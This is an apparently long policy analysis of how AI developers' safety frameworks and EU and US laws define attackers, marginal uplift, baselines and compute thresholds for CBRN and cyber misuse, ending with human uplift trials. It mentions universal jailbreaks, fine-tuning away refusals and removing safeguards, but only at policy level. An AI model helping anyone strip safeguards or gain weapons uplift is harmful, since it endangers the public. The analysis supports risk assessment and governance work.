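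Anthropic made a related argument in May 2025, when it excluded sophisticated insiders from one of its security standards. It reasoned that the danger from known weapons comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they are more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights. This argument is closer to a weighted sum than to a named-actor rule, because it depends on how many people would gain access by each route. But a single theft could give just as many people access if the thief published the weights.

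### Six attributes of an attacker

Labels such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" omit a lot about an attacker. Zhang proposes that developers describe each attacker by six attributes, each with four or five tiers, for 29 in all. The table below applies them to one of his examples, a criminal group of five, and to Magic's undergraduate, who has the most exact profile in the survey.

| Attribute | Lowest and highest tier | Criminal group | Magic's undergraduate |
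|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Typing prompts; making breakthroughs in the field | Builds workflows around models | Not stated |
| Domain knowledge | None; mastery | Knows the main concepts | A talented computer science student |
| Organisation | One to four people; 100 or more with formal institutions | Five people with an informal leader | Not stated |
| Infrastructure | Public resources; large permanent facilities | Commercial attack tools and rented infrastructure | Not stated |
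| Money | Under $1,000; over $10 million | $50,000 to $1 million | $1 million for computing |
| Time | Under a day; over six months | A day to a week | Three months |

Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programmers, thus specifies three of the six attributes. RAND's example of an OC2 attacker covers five, all except skill with AI. Magic's wording also concerns the student's final ability, namely whether he or she would have "a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure", but Magic does not define "substantial".

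The profile of the criminal group affects how evaluators should test a model. The group already has money and technical skill but knows little about its targets, so Zhang suggests measuring whether the model speeds up research on a target and reduces the expertise an attack requires. He also suggests spreading the test over several sessions, because the group would work for days. Evaluators who knew only that the attackers were "moderately capable" might limit the test to one afternoon of hacking puzzles.

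Such details lead to Zhang's claim that nobody can check whether a test is realistic without knowing the attacker. OpenAI aims to approximate the high end of the effort attackers would make to draw out a model's abilities, and Microsoft wants evaluators to extrapolate to the resources "available to actors". Evaluators can't set a budget from either aim without knowing which actors are meant. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google does, except in AI research, where Google expects no other group to try much harder than it does.

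Meta's cyber tests show how much can depend on the number of tries a model gets. A model stays in Meta's lowest risk class if it solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten tries at each challenge. A model that solved any given challenge on 1.4% of tries would score about 13% with ten tries and stay well within the lowest class. With a hundred tries, it would score about 76%, above the threshold. Which score is realistic depends on how long the attacker can keep trying.

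Evaluators can avoid part of the problem if they try to find the most that anyone could get out of the model, rather than imitate a particular attacker. Meta says it aims for such an upper bound, and lets models keep working up to their maximum text length or until their performance stops improving. If more money no longer helps, the attacker's exact budget matters less. But the result holds only for the methods the evaluators tried, and a more inventive attacker might find a better one.

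The six attributes describe means, so an assessor cannot use them to estimate how many people would try, which the weighted sum requires. The evidence behind some tiers is also thin. Zhang based the time tiers for physical attacks on 272 terrorism cases with usable dates. For cyberattacks, he used the time intruders spend inside a system before anyone notices them, which had a median of 14 days in 2025 and excludes their preparation. He treats both as rough guides.

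### Why companies keep the wording loose

Companies give several reasons for not being more exact. Anthropic says it has found detailed lists of future safeguards too rigid, and prefers to specify what kind of argument a developer should make and which actors it should address. It had already dropped some fixed testing rules in 2024 because new research can make them obsolete. Google says its assessments often involve subjective judgement, and it may wait until a model reaches a threshold before choosing safeguards, based on the threats at that time. Meta withholds the detailed steps of its threat scenarios while it works out how to balance transparency against security.

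Meta's concern is a good reason to withhold which step of a weapons process a model makes easier, but a much weaker one for withholding an attacker's education, budget or deadline. Magic published all three, and Anthropic's footnote about its well-resourced team contains no information a terrorist could use.

The argument from changing conditions is stronger, but a company can state an exact profile and revise it later, as Anthropic did in May. Anthropic itself acknowledges that under loose wording, two developers may have very different ideas of what counts as a good risk assessment. Loose wording also lets a company decide who the attacker is after seeing the test results. Zhang proposes borrowing a practice from medicine and economics, where researchers often register their plans before a trial. Developers would publish a full profile of the attacker before testing, outside auditors would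 check that the tests matched it, and a public register would record both.

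## Whose means count in AI laws and official guidance

Coverage under the main AI laws in Europe and the United States depends on the amount of computing used to train a model, not on a legislated profile of the attacker. Attackers matter only later, when the developer of a covered model has to assess its risks.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act places extra duties on providers, the companies that develop general-purpose models and put them on the market, if their models carry "systemic risk". The definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3* tie this risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through either the model's reach or actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, security and the like. An assessor therefore compares the model with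 other models, and the definition mentions no attacker.

Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of computer arithmetic). A provider can contest this presumption by showing what the model can and cannot do (*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold. None of this matches any of the four rules, which all require an estimate of what some actor could do.

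Elsewhere the Act comes closer to the weighted-sum rule. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and that probability depends on how many people try to cause harm and how able they are. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, adds that systemic risk increases with a model's reach and depends on the conditions of misuse, the release strategy and the potential to remove guardrails.

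### The Code of Practice

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers in more detail. Providers can follow the code to show that they meet their duties, though it states that doing so is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers.

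The full text of the code's safety chapter, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, contains different rules for different tasks.

| Task | Whose means the provider must consider | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | "Misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario" | Named-actor, but the provider picks the actor |
| Estimating the risk | All malicious actors, including their potential number, capacity and motivation | Weighted-sum |
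| Guarding the weights | Non-state groups of a stated size and budget, insiders, and other expected attackers | Named-actor, with a minimum fixed in the text |

In testing, the provider must at least match the relevant actors' ability to draw out what the model can do. The same passage requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation, including fine-tuning, whoever the attacker is. The provider also writes the scenarios, but choosing a weak attacker, such as a lone graduate with no programming experience, would not make the test much easier. Few criminals could do better than state-of-the-art elicitation, so the test comes close to the worst case as far as skill with AI goes.

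Evaluators who get everything they can out of a model still have to decide what other means the graduate in the scenario has, such as a laboratory and the skill to use it. The code lists human uplift studies among its examples of suitable methods but does not specify who should take part.

It is clearer about the kinds of harm. For both CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, the risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the damage they could do. Righetti drew a similar distinction between spreading known skills and extending what the most skilled can do. A company that tested only novices would probably cover the first kind of harm but miss much of the second.

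The code describes the thief more exactly than any other actor. Its non-state attacker is comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, and who already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target. This profile covers all of Zhang's six attributes except skill with AI, so it is more complete than Magic's profile of an undergraduate. The code has no comparable profile of the person who would misuse the model. Its minimum list of thieves also omits states, although a provider may have to include them among its "other expected threat actors".

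A model is exempt from the security rules if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. One company's release can therefore end another company's duty to guard its weights. But a model that is weaker overall may still be better at a particular dangerous task, and the exemption does not specify which capabilities to compare.

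### California and New York

*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of several listed things in that incident, such as providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.

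"Expert-level" describes the help rather than the person who receives it. If a model gives the same expert plan to a first-year student and a trained virologist, the help is expert-level in both cases, even though the student may be unable to carry out the plan and the virologist may not need it. Their means matter because the rest of the definition requires that someone be able to turn the help into mass casualties, though the statute does not limit who that might be.

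SB 53 is probably closest to the worst-case rule, with "foreseeable" limiting it to plausible actors. But a "material" risk could mean the total risk from everyone who might try, which would make it a weighted sum. The definition gives no probability that would settle which reading is correct.

The wording is narrower for cyberattacks. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a model's conduct counts only if it happens without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. If a skilled criminal used a model to attack a power grid but directed it at every stage, the attack would appear to fall outside this part of the definition, however much the model helped, though the EU code would cover it.

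SB 53 also excludes risks from information in a model's output if the information is publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. A developer compares the output with public sources and need not consider who is reading. A virology paper counts as public even if a student could never have found or understood it. But an explanation of the paper that corrects the student's mistakes may not be substantially similar to any public source.

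An earlier California bill did name a reference actor in its exclusion for public information. SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from other public sources. The exclusion might not have covered a specialist paper that only a virologist could track down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

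SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to write detailed safety frameworks, according to MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation. In practice, this gives the companies much of the choice over which attacker to assume.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments aligning it with California's law in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators replaced much of the original text with California's, and the final version covers the same models as California's law (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*).

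The original New York wording set a higher threshold for harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. At Righetti's central estimate of about 1% a year, a developer can foresee an AI-assisted epidemic but would hardly call it probable. The state's Department of Financial Services now has broad power to make rules under the act and may yet describe attackers more precisely.

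Both state laws face some political risk. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, as Davis Wright Tremaine reported in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

### NIST's draft guidance

NIST, the US standards agency, published the misuse guidelines of its U.S. AI Safety Institute as draft AI 800-1. The voluntary guidelines include example attackers, so they come closest to a named-actor rule with several actors. However, the institute warns that a developer may be unable to reproduce such an attacker's time, infrastructure or niche expertise. The guidelines apply only to marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists.

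Their scope comes from a definition in an executive order by President Biden, which his successor revoked. The definition includes models that make it substantially easier for "non-experts" to develop or use CBRN weapons. Its cyberattack provision specifies no level of expertise. The definition also covers models that someone could easily modify to make them dangerous, so a developer has to assess more than the version it plans to release.

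### What "foreseeable" adds

The AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Strictly, the term applies to AI systems (finished products), not to the models inside them. The Act's definition of systemic risk refers to "reasonably foreseeable negative effects", and SB 53 refers to a "foreseeable" risk. All three wordings exclude harms that nobody could reasonably have expected.

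The test depends first on what a developer knows or ought to know. An attacker's means matter insofar as the developer should anticipate them. If a criminal group privately discovers a way to remove a model's safeguards and a researcher later publishes the same method, the group's means don't change, but the developer can no longer credibly call the attack unforeseeable.

A developer cannot avoid the test by refusing to look, because "reasonably" sets a standard that does not depend on what one company notices. The EU code raises this standard in practice by requiring providers to gather information from outside the company (it suggests expert interviews and incident databases) and to update their reports when serious incidents undermine their reasons for thinking a model safe. A company that does this will find it harder to say it never considered a particular attacker.

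A foreseeability standard still doesn't specify how much money or training to assume an actor has. *Risk without borders*, an analysis by the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, argues that "reasonably foreseeable" can be read in so many ways that it weakens enforcement. It cites OpenAI's argument in court that use of ChatGPT for self-harm was misuse for which the company was not responsible. OpenAI's descriptions of that misuse included "unforeseeable use". The company disputed what it should have foreseen even though the case did not involve an attacker with special means. A dispute over a well-funded team with an unfamiliar method would be harder to settle.

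The think tank also complains that the AI Act covers biological weapons only through its general provisions on systemic risk. This is a fair description of the Act's articles, but the code requires every signatory to assess CBRN risks. Most of the uncertainty is about which people the assessment should consider.

### A company that republishes a modified model

A hypothetical company with $80 million in annual revenue downloads an open-weight model that its original developer trained using 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The company fine-tunes the model on biology papers and trains it to refuse fewer questions, because refusals annoyed its customers, mostly drug researchers. This takes 6 × 10²² operations, or 0.1% of the original training compute. The company then publishes the new weights, and a malicious graduate student downloads them.

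Under the AI Act, the original developer has to assess the risk because its model is above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. If it follows the code, it must consider attackers who would fine-tune the model themselves, and because it is releasing the weights, its safeguards must be robust enough against such attacks. It should also count the company's work among the student's means, even though the company is not a misuse actor.

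The company itself probably has no such duty. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a business that modifies a model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. In this case that would be 2 × 10²⁵ operations, over 300 times what the company used. But the Commission's underlying test, in guidelines quoted by PYMNTS, is whether the change makes a significant difference to the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". Removing refusals could make a large difference to the risk with very little compute, so a change could meet this test and still fall below the threshold.

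SB 53 does not require anyone to assess an actor's means. Even with the fine-tuning included, training compute totals about 6.01 × 10²⁵ operations, below California's threshold of 10²⁶. If the original model had been large enough, its developer would have been covered, but the company's revenue would still have been too low to trigger the duty to write a safety framework.

SB 1047, by contrast, would have required the original developer of a model above its size threshold to take reasonable care that copies modified by others did not cause or materially enable critical harm. This duty would not have applied if the later training was itself very large. The bill would have placed responsibility on the only party that can prevent the release altogether, but it would also have made that developer answer for choices it could neither see nor control.

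NIST's draft is the only one of these texts that gives the smaller company a clear role, though following it is voluntary. It advises businesses that adapt models to start from the original developer's information and then manage the risks of their own version. To follow this advice, the company would have to consider what the student could do with the model it is about to publish, a model it knows better than the original developer does.

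### Triggers that name no actor

Regulators justify a compute threshold largely by the certainty it gives companies. The European Commission wrote its guidelines to give companies legal certainty about when the duties apply, according to its *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Training takes a lot of planning, and developers allocate the computing in advance, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* sets out, so a provider can know before training starts that its model will exceed the threshold. The model's abilities, however, may become clear only after release.

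Compute is also easier to check. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson called a lower compute threshold, which helps decide whether a model is general-purpose, fairly straightforward for companies to assess. An inspector can examine computing records, but might need biologists, volunteers and secret information about weapons to verify a claim that a model would not help a science graduate make a pathogen. A trigger based on an actor would also be circular, because a company would have to do much of the assessment to learn whether it was required.

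However, the threshold can catch models that pose little danger. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU code assumed it would apply to between five and 15 providers. Their statement, which the Future of Life Institute publishes with the code, cites estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. The legal definition concerns the most advanced models, but the threshold stays fixed as more advanced models appear. The chairs want the Commission to update the threshold and consider other thresholds based partly on capability.

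A compute threshold can also miss dangerous models. The U.S. AI Safety Institute considers compute and model size useful guides in some cases, but says they have "limited precision" and an uncertain relationship to misuse risk. It adds that many smaller models built for a single field can also cause harm, although its guidelines don't cover them. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he similarly warned that small specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which also relies on a compute threshold.

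The AI Act has ways to correct both errors. Providers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can change the threshold or designate a smaller model, considering factors such as its number of users and the tools it can access, as the European Commission's *Recital 111* explains. The code also lightens some duties for models that are no riskier than one a provider has already assessed.

These corrections work better for harmless models than for dangerous ones. A provider knows when its harmless model crosses the threshold and has a strong reason to object. But the Commission has to notice a small, dangerous model before it can act, and by then the weights may already be public.

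## Marginal uplift and the choice of baseline

Uplift depends on who the actor is and what that actor already has. Two companies that name the same attacker can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model if one compares it with a search engine and the other with a chatbot released a month earlier.

### Four baselines

Suppose a science graduate using a new model has a 10% chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task. The invented figures below show how much of that 10% an assessor would attribute to the model under four baselines.

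| What the graduate already has | Chance without the new model | Absolute gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools, only training and memory | 0.1% | 9.9 points | 100 |
| Internet search | 2% | 8 points | 5 |
| Internet search and an existing open-weight model | 8% | 2 points | 1.25 |
| All of these and other companies' hosted models | 10% | 0 points | 1 |

If the capability threshold is a gain of five percentage points, the model crosses it when measured against the first two baselines but not the other two.

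Assessors rarely use the first baseline, since real attackers have the internet. Vaccaro and colleagues would give the comparison group search engines and documentation, so that researchers don't understate what people can do without AI. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), studies of biological and cyber risks typically use internet search as the baseline. Murray and colleagues also leave language models out of their baseline, which they estimate largely from the frequency of past attacks.

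Search is a less stable baseline than it seems, because many search engines now show AI-written answers. OpenAI avoids this problem by comparing novices with people who have unlimited access to the tools of 2021. But nobody can give volunteers the internet of 2021, so researchers have to approximate it.

An open-weight model belongs in the baseline if the attacker can run it, and its developer cannot withdraw it later. A hosted model belongs there only to the extent that its safeguards fail to stop the attacker. If the other companies in the example improved their filters enough to stop the graduate, the baseline would drop from 10% to 8%, and the new model would then add two percentage points. A developer who had already published the new model's weights because they added nothing could not take them back.

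*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* divides baselines into those without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, and those that include the most dangerous models already available. Its review of company policies found that developers do not consistently specify which they mean. Amazon's framework, for example, compares a model with "other publicly available research or existing tools", which might or might not include other companies' models.

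Companies are just as vague about how much uplift is too much. Amazon's threshold is "material" uplift, while other companies write "significant" or "meaningful". The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers must judge for themselves what these words require. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The median score was 18%, and no company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Two companies could accept every number in the table above and still disagree about whether a two-point gain is material.

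### Ratio, absolute gain and final ability

The table gives the absolute gain and the ratio for each baseline. Final ability, the chance of success with the model, is 10% in every row, so it is the only one of the three measures that does not depend on the baseline.

Ratios are useful when researchers do not know the true baseline. A trial with harmless bacteria cannot show how often a terrorist would succeed, but it might show that a model triples the success rate, and researchers may hope that the same ratio applies to the real task. They still need the baseline to work out how much harm the model would add. If the yearly probability of an attack is somewhere between 0.01% and 1%, tripling it adds between 0.02 and 2 percentage points.

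Ratios also have a ceiling that can hide gains by skilled people. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest designing studies to detect the smallest effect that matters for safety, and give a fivefold increase as an example. A virologist who succeeds 30% of the time unaided cannot show a fivefold increase, because certain success would be only a 3.3-fold increase. A fivefold threshold would exclude everyone whose baseline chance of success is above 20%.

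*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. For rare catastrophic harm, absolute gain is the best of the three measures for deciding about a single release, provided the assessor multiplies it by the harm. If an attack would kill a million people, a gain of 0.1 percentage points in its yearly probability amounts to 1,000 expected deaths a year. Righetti's central estimates for an AI-assisted epidemic differ by only 0.85 points, so a five-point threshold that suits a laboratory exercise would be far too high for the yearly probability of an epidemic.

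Final ability is more useful to a government deciding how much to spend on defences. The Frontier Model Forum warns that as generally available tools improve, each new model may seem to add the same amount or less, even as its absolute capabilities become dangerous enough to need a response from society. A health ministry that looked only at the last row of the table would see a gain of zero and miss that one graduate in ten would succeed.

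### The marginal-risk argument

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what already exists. The idea gained ground in AI policy partly through a 2024 paper on open models by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cited that paper the same year and advised that thresholds for existing dangers, such as cyberattacks, should usually refer to the increase AI causes rather than the total. The Frontier Model Forum now treats heightened marginal risk as one of four features that make a danger suitable for a company's safety framework. A model that is only "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools" does not heighten marginal risk in this sense.

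The marginal uplift argument is most persuasive when an equally capable model is already free to download. Anyone who would misuse the new model can misuse the existing one with the same chance of success, so withholding the new model would prevent no attacks and would deny everyone else its benefits.

Tse and colleagues apply this reasoning to open-weight models. They recommend the most intensive testing for releases that exceed the best closed models and lighter measures for those well below them. They also point out that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with these baselines.

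Precedents from other industries are mixed. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) cites a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. In biosecurity, people sometimes reason that one more laboratory adds little risk if many already work with the same virus, though those laboratories operate under strict rules. But an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures by pointing out that a competitor had killed more passengers.

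The argument can go wrong if a developer compares its model with one rival at a time. Suppose an attack has two steps. An existing model gives its user a 90% chance at the first step and 10% at the second, and a new model does the reverse. Either model alone gives a 9% chance of completing the attack, so the new model seems to add nothing. But an attacker who uses each model for the step it does better has an 81% chance. The developer should therefore compare everything attackers have now with everything they would have after the release.

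Even this comparison gives an odd result when two companies release equivalent models. Each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, because attackers would use the other. But if both companies withdrew their models, attackers would have neither. The problem is worse if the baseline includes models that developers only expect competitors to release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

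### Baseline drift

Critics also object that many small increases can add up to a large one. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep", and Williams and colleagues compare it to boiling a frog. The objection has four premises:

1. Developers compare each new model with the best models already available.
2. They release a model if it increases the risk by less than some limit.
3. Each released model becomes part of the baseline for the next one.
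4. Nothing limits the number of releases or the total increase.

The total risk can therefore rise far beyond what any developer would have accepted in a single release. Suppose an attack has a yearly probability of 1%, and each release raises that probability by 10% of its current value. After ten releases it is about 2.6% (1.1¹⁰ times the original), though no single release added more than 0.24 percentage points. Five companies that each released two models a year would reach that level in one year.

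*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that using existing models as the baseline could make the overall risk grow exponentially. That is correct if each release may add a set percentage of the current risk, as in this example. If developers instead allowed a fixed 0.1 percentage points per release, ten releases would take the risk from 1% to 2%, and it would keep rising with further releases, though more slowly than under exponential growth. Tse and colleagues, citing Bengio and colleagues, make the same point about open-weight releases, which can each look acceptable but together increase the risk substantially.

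Defenders of the marginal-risk argument can reply that it applies only to models that add no risk, and that any number of such models still add none. This is a good answer in principle, but developers can rarely distinguish no added risk from a small amount. A human trial designed to detect a fivefold increase would almost certainly miss a 10% increase, so a company could honestly report "no significant uplift" for ten releases in a row even if each one added some risk. The risk may also fall between releases as defences improve, so a series of small increases doesn't prove that the total has risen, and someone has to measure it to find out.

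One remedy is to fix the baseline at a date, as OpenAI does with 2021 and Anthropic with 2023. If developers in the example compared the risk from every model with the original 1% and allowed it to rise by at most half, to 1.5%, they would not release the fifth model, which would raise the risk to 1.61%.

The Frontier Model Forum objects that a fixed baseline could handicap careful developers if others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and that it ignores changes in the threat unrelated to AI. A fixed baseline also becomes less informative over time, because once a dangerous capability is freely available, every new model that has it will exceed the baseline, even if withdrawing that model would prevent no harm.

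A cumulative cap would limit the total instead. In the example, a cap of 2% would allow only seven releases. It would be hard to decide who may use the allowance, since seven careless companies could exhaust it before a careful one was ready. No company can enforce a cap on its competitors, so the cap would need a regulator or an agreement across the industry.

Published proposals are more modest. Tse and colleagues want developers to periodically review whether the cumulative trend in capabilities has changed the appropriate threshold for release. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use and be prepared to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

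A developer could also report the gain over both a fixed baseline and a current one. The current baseline is better for estimating what withholding the model would prevent, while the fixed baseline would reveal the drift.

### Clauses about rivals' releases

Some companies have turned the marginal-risk argument into rules for weakening their own safeguards. Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025 at least six of thirteen organisations with safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

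Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. From October 2024, it could reconsider its safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but kept a narrower provision about the security of model weights.

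OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the most detailed clause. It applies if another company develops or releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability, OpenAI's two threshold levels, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It may then adjust its own safeguards on three conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
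- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

The clause applies a moving baseline only to the strength of the safeguards. A model needs safeguards if it helps novices enough to reach the High level for biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI still measures that help against the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, a rival's release cannot move a model below the threshold.

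OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, also considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployments when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release. The framework does not attach the three conditions to that judgement.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it. Stelling and colleagues worry that companies that measure risk against their competitors could weaken their standards together. OpenAI's third condition prevents it from lowering its standards to those of the least careful company, but allows standards that are only slightly higher. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the first condition, which is hard to meet.

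Suppose 1,000 people a year ask a company's model for help with an attack, and its safeguards stop 99% of them. Those 990 people then try a rival's equally capable model, which stops 50%, so 505 people get help in all. If the company relaxes its safeguards until they stop only 60%, it is still stricter than the rival, but the total rises to 700. If nobody tries the rival, the same change raises the number who get help from 10 to 400.

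When everyone switches to the rival model, relaxing safeguards makes no difference only if the rival stops nobody, because all 1,000 then get help either way. An open-weight model comes close to stopping nobody if attackers can easily remove its safeguards and run it themselves, but a hosted model with mediocre filters does not.

OpenAI would also have to find out how capable the rival's model is and how well its safeguards work. Williams and colleagues note that companies keep some safeguards confidential and that developers struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, for example, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold. A company can download and test a rival's open-weight model, but for a hosted one it may have to rely on outside testing and whatever the rival publishes.

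The clause may soon change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. As written in 2025, the clause covers that level too. If a rival released a model without safeguards, OpenAI could therefore justify weakening its own, even on a model that can attack well-defended systems without human guidance.

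## What uplift studies have measured, and in whom

In a human uplift trial, the reference actor is whoever the researchers recruit, and the baseline is whatever the comparison group is allowed to use. Such trials are still rare. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic was the only one of seven leading AI companies to have reported one by July 2025. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists ten earlier studies of CBRN uplift, only two of which had at least 100 participants.

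The first trials found little uplift. Researchers at RAND had 15 small teams plan biological attacks, some with AI models from summer 2023 and some with only the internet, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students in 2024 and found at most a mild gain. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 2.53 times as high as those who had only the internet. All three trials were paper exercises in which nobody had to carry out the steps in practice.

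### Novices in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The non-profit Active Site ran it, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Its 153 participants had spent no more than two weeks doing the relevant kinds of laboratory work. Most were undergraduates. Half came from biological subjects, about a third from other sciences and engineering, and the rest mainly from the humanities, so many were new to this laboratory work but not to biology.

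A statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3 and Claude Opus 4 from the start and GPT-5 for the last two weeks. The filters that normally block dangerous requests were off. The internet-only group could search the web and watch videos, but the organisers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Neither group could message other people for help.

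Each participant worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours). The five tasks together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the trial used a harmless virus. The organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and stated the goals but gave no instructions, so participants had to work out a method and pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

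Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI either more than doubling the chance of success or cutting it by about three quarters.

Because there were so few successes to compare, the researchers later pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 86% that it helps at all. This is weaker evidence than the registered measure, because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the data, but other results also suggest that AI helps. The AI group succeeded at growing cells more often than the other group (69% compared with 55%) and about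 six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step.

The main result does not prove that the models gave no help. The researchers chose the trial's size expecting success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they actually saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is better at ruling out large effects. A fivefold gain, which Vaccaro and colleagues gave as an example of one that matters for safety, is well outside the interval for a typical task.

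This trial's results apply to a lone beginner, often with some classroom biology, who has a well-stocked laboratory, about 150 hours and nobody to ask for help. Few attackers would have such a laboratory, so the success rates in both groups are probably too high for a beginner who has to set one up in secret. The ratio between the two rates could be too high or too low for that beginner, because the trial did not test whether AI helps people obtain equipment and materials.

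### What people expected, and why the models fell short

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the three groups' answers.

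| Median forecast of people completing the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate. Their largest error concerned beginners working without AI, since they expected over four times as many to succeed as did. This may be partly chance, because there were only 17 virologists. But an expert who overestimates beginners will also overestimate s₀, the chance of success without the model, in any calculation of uplift.

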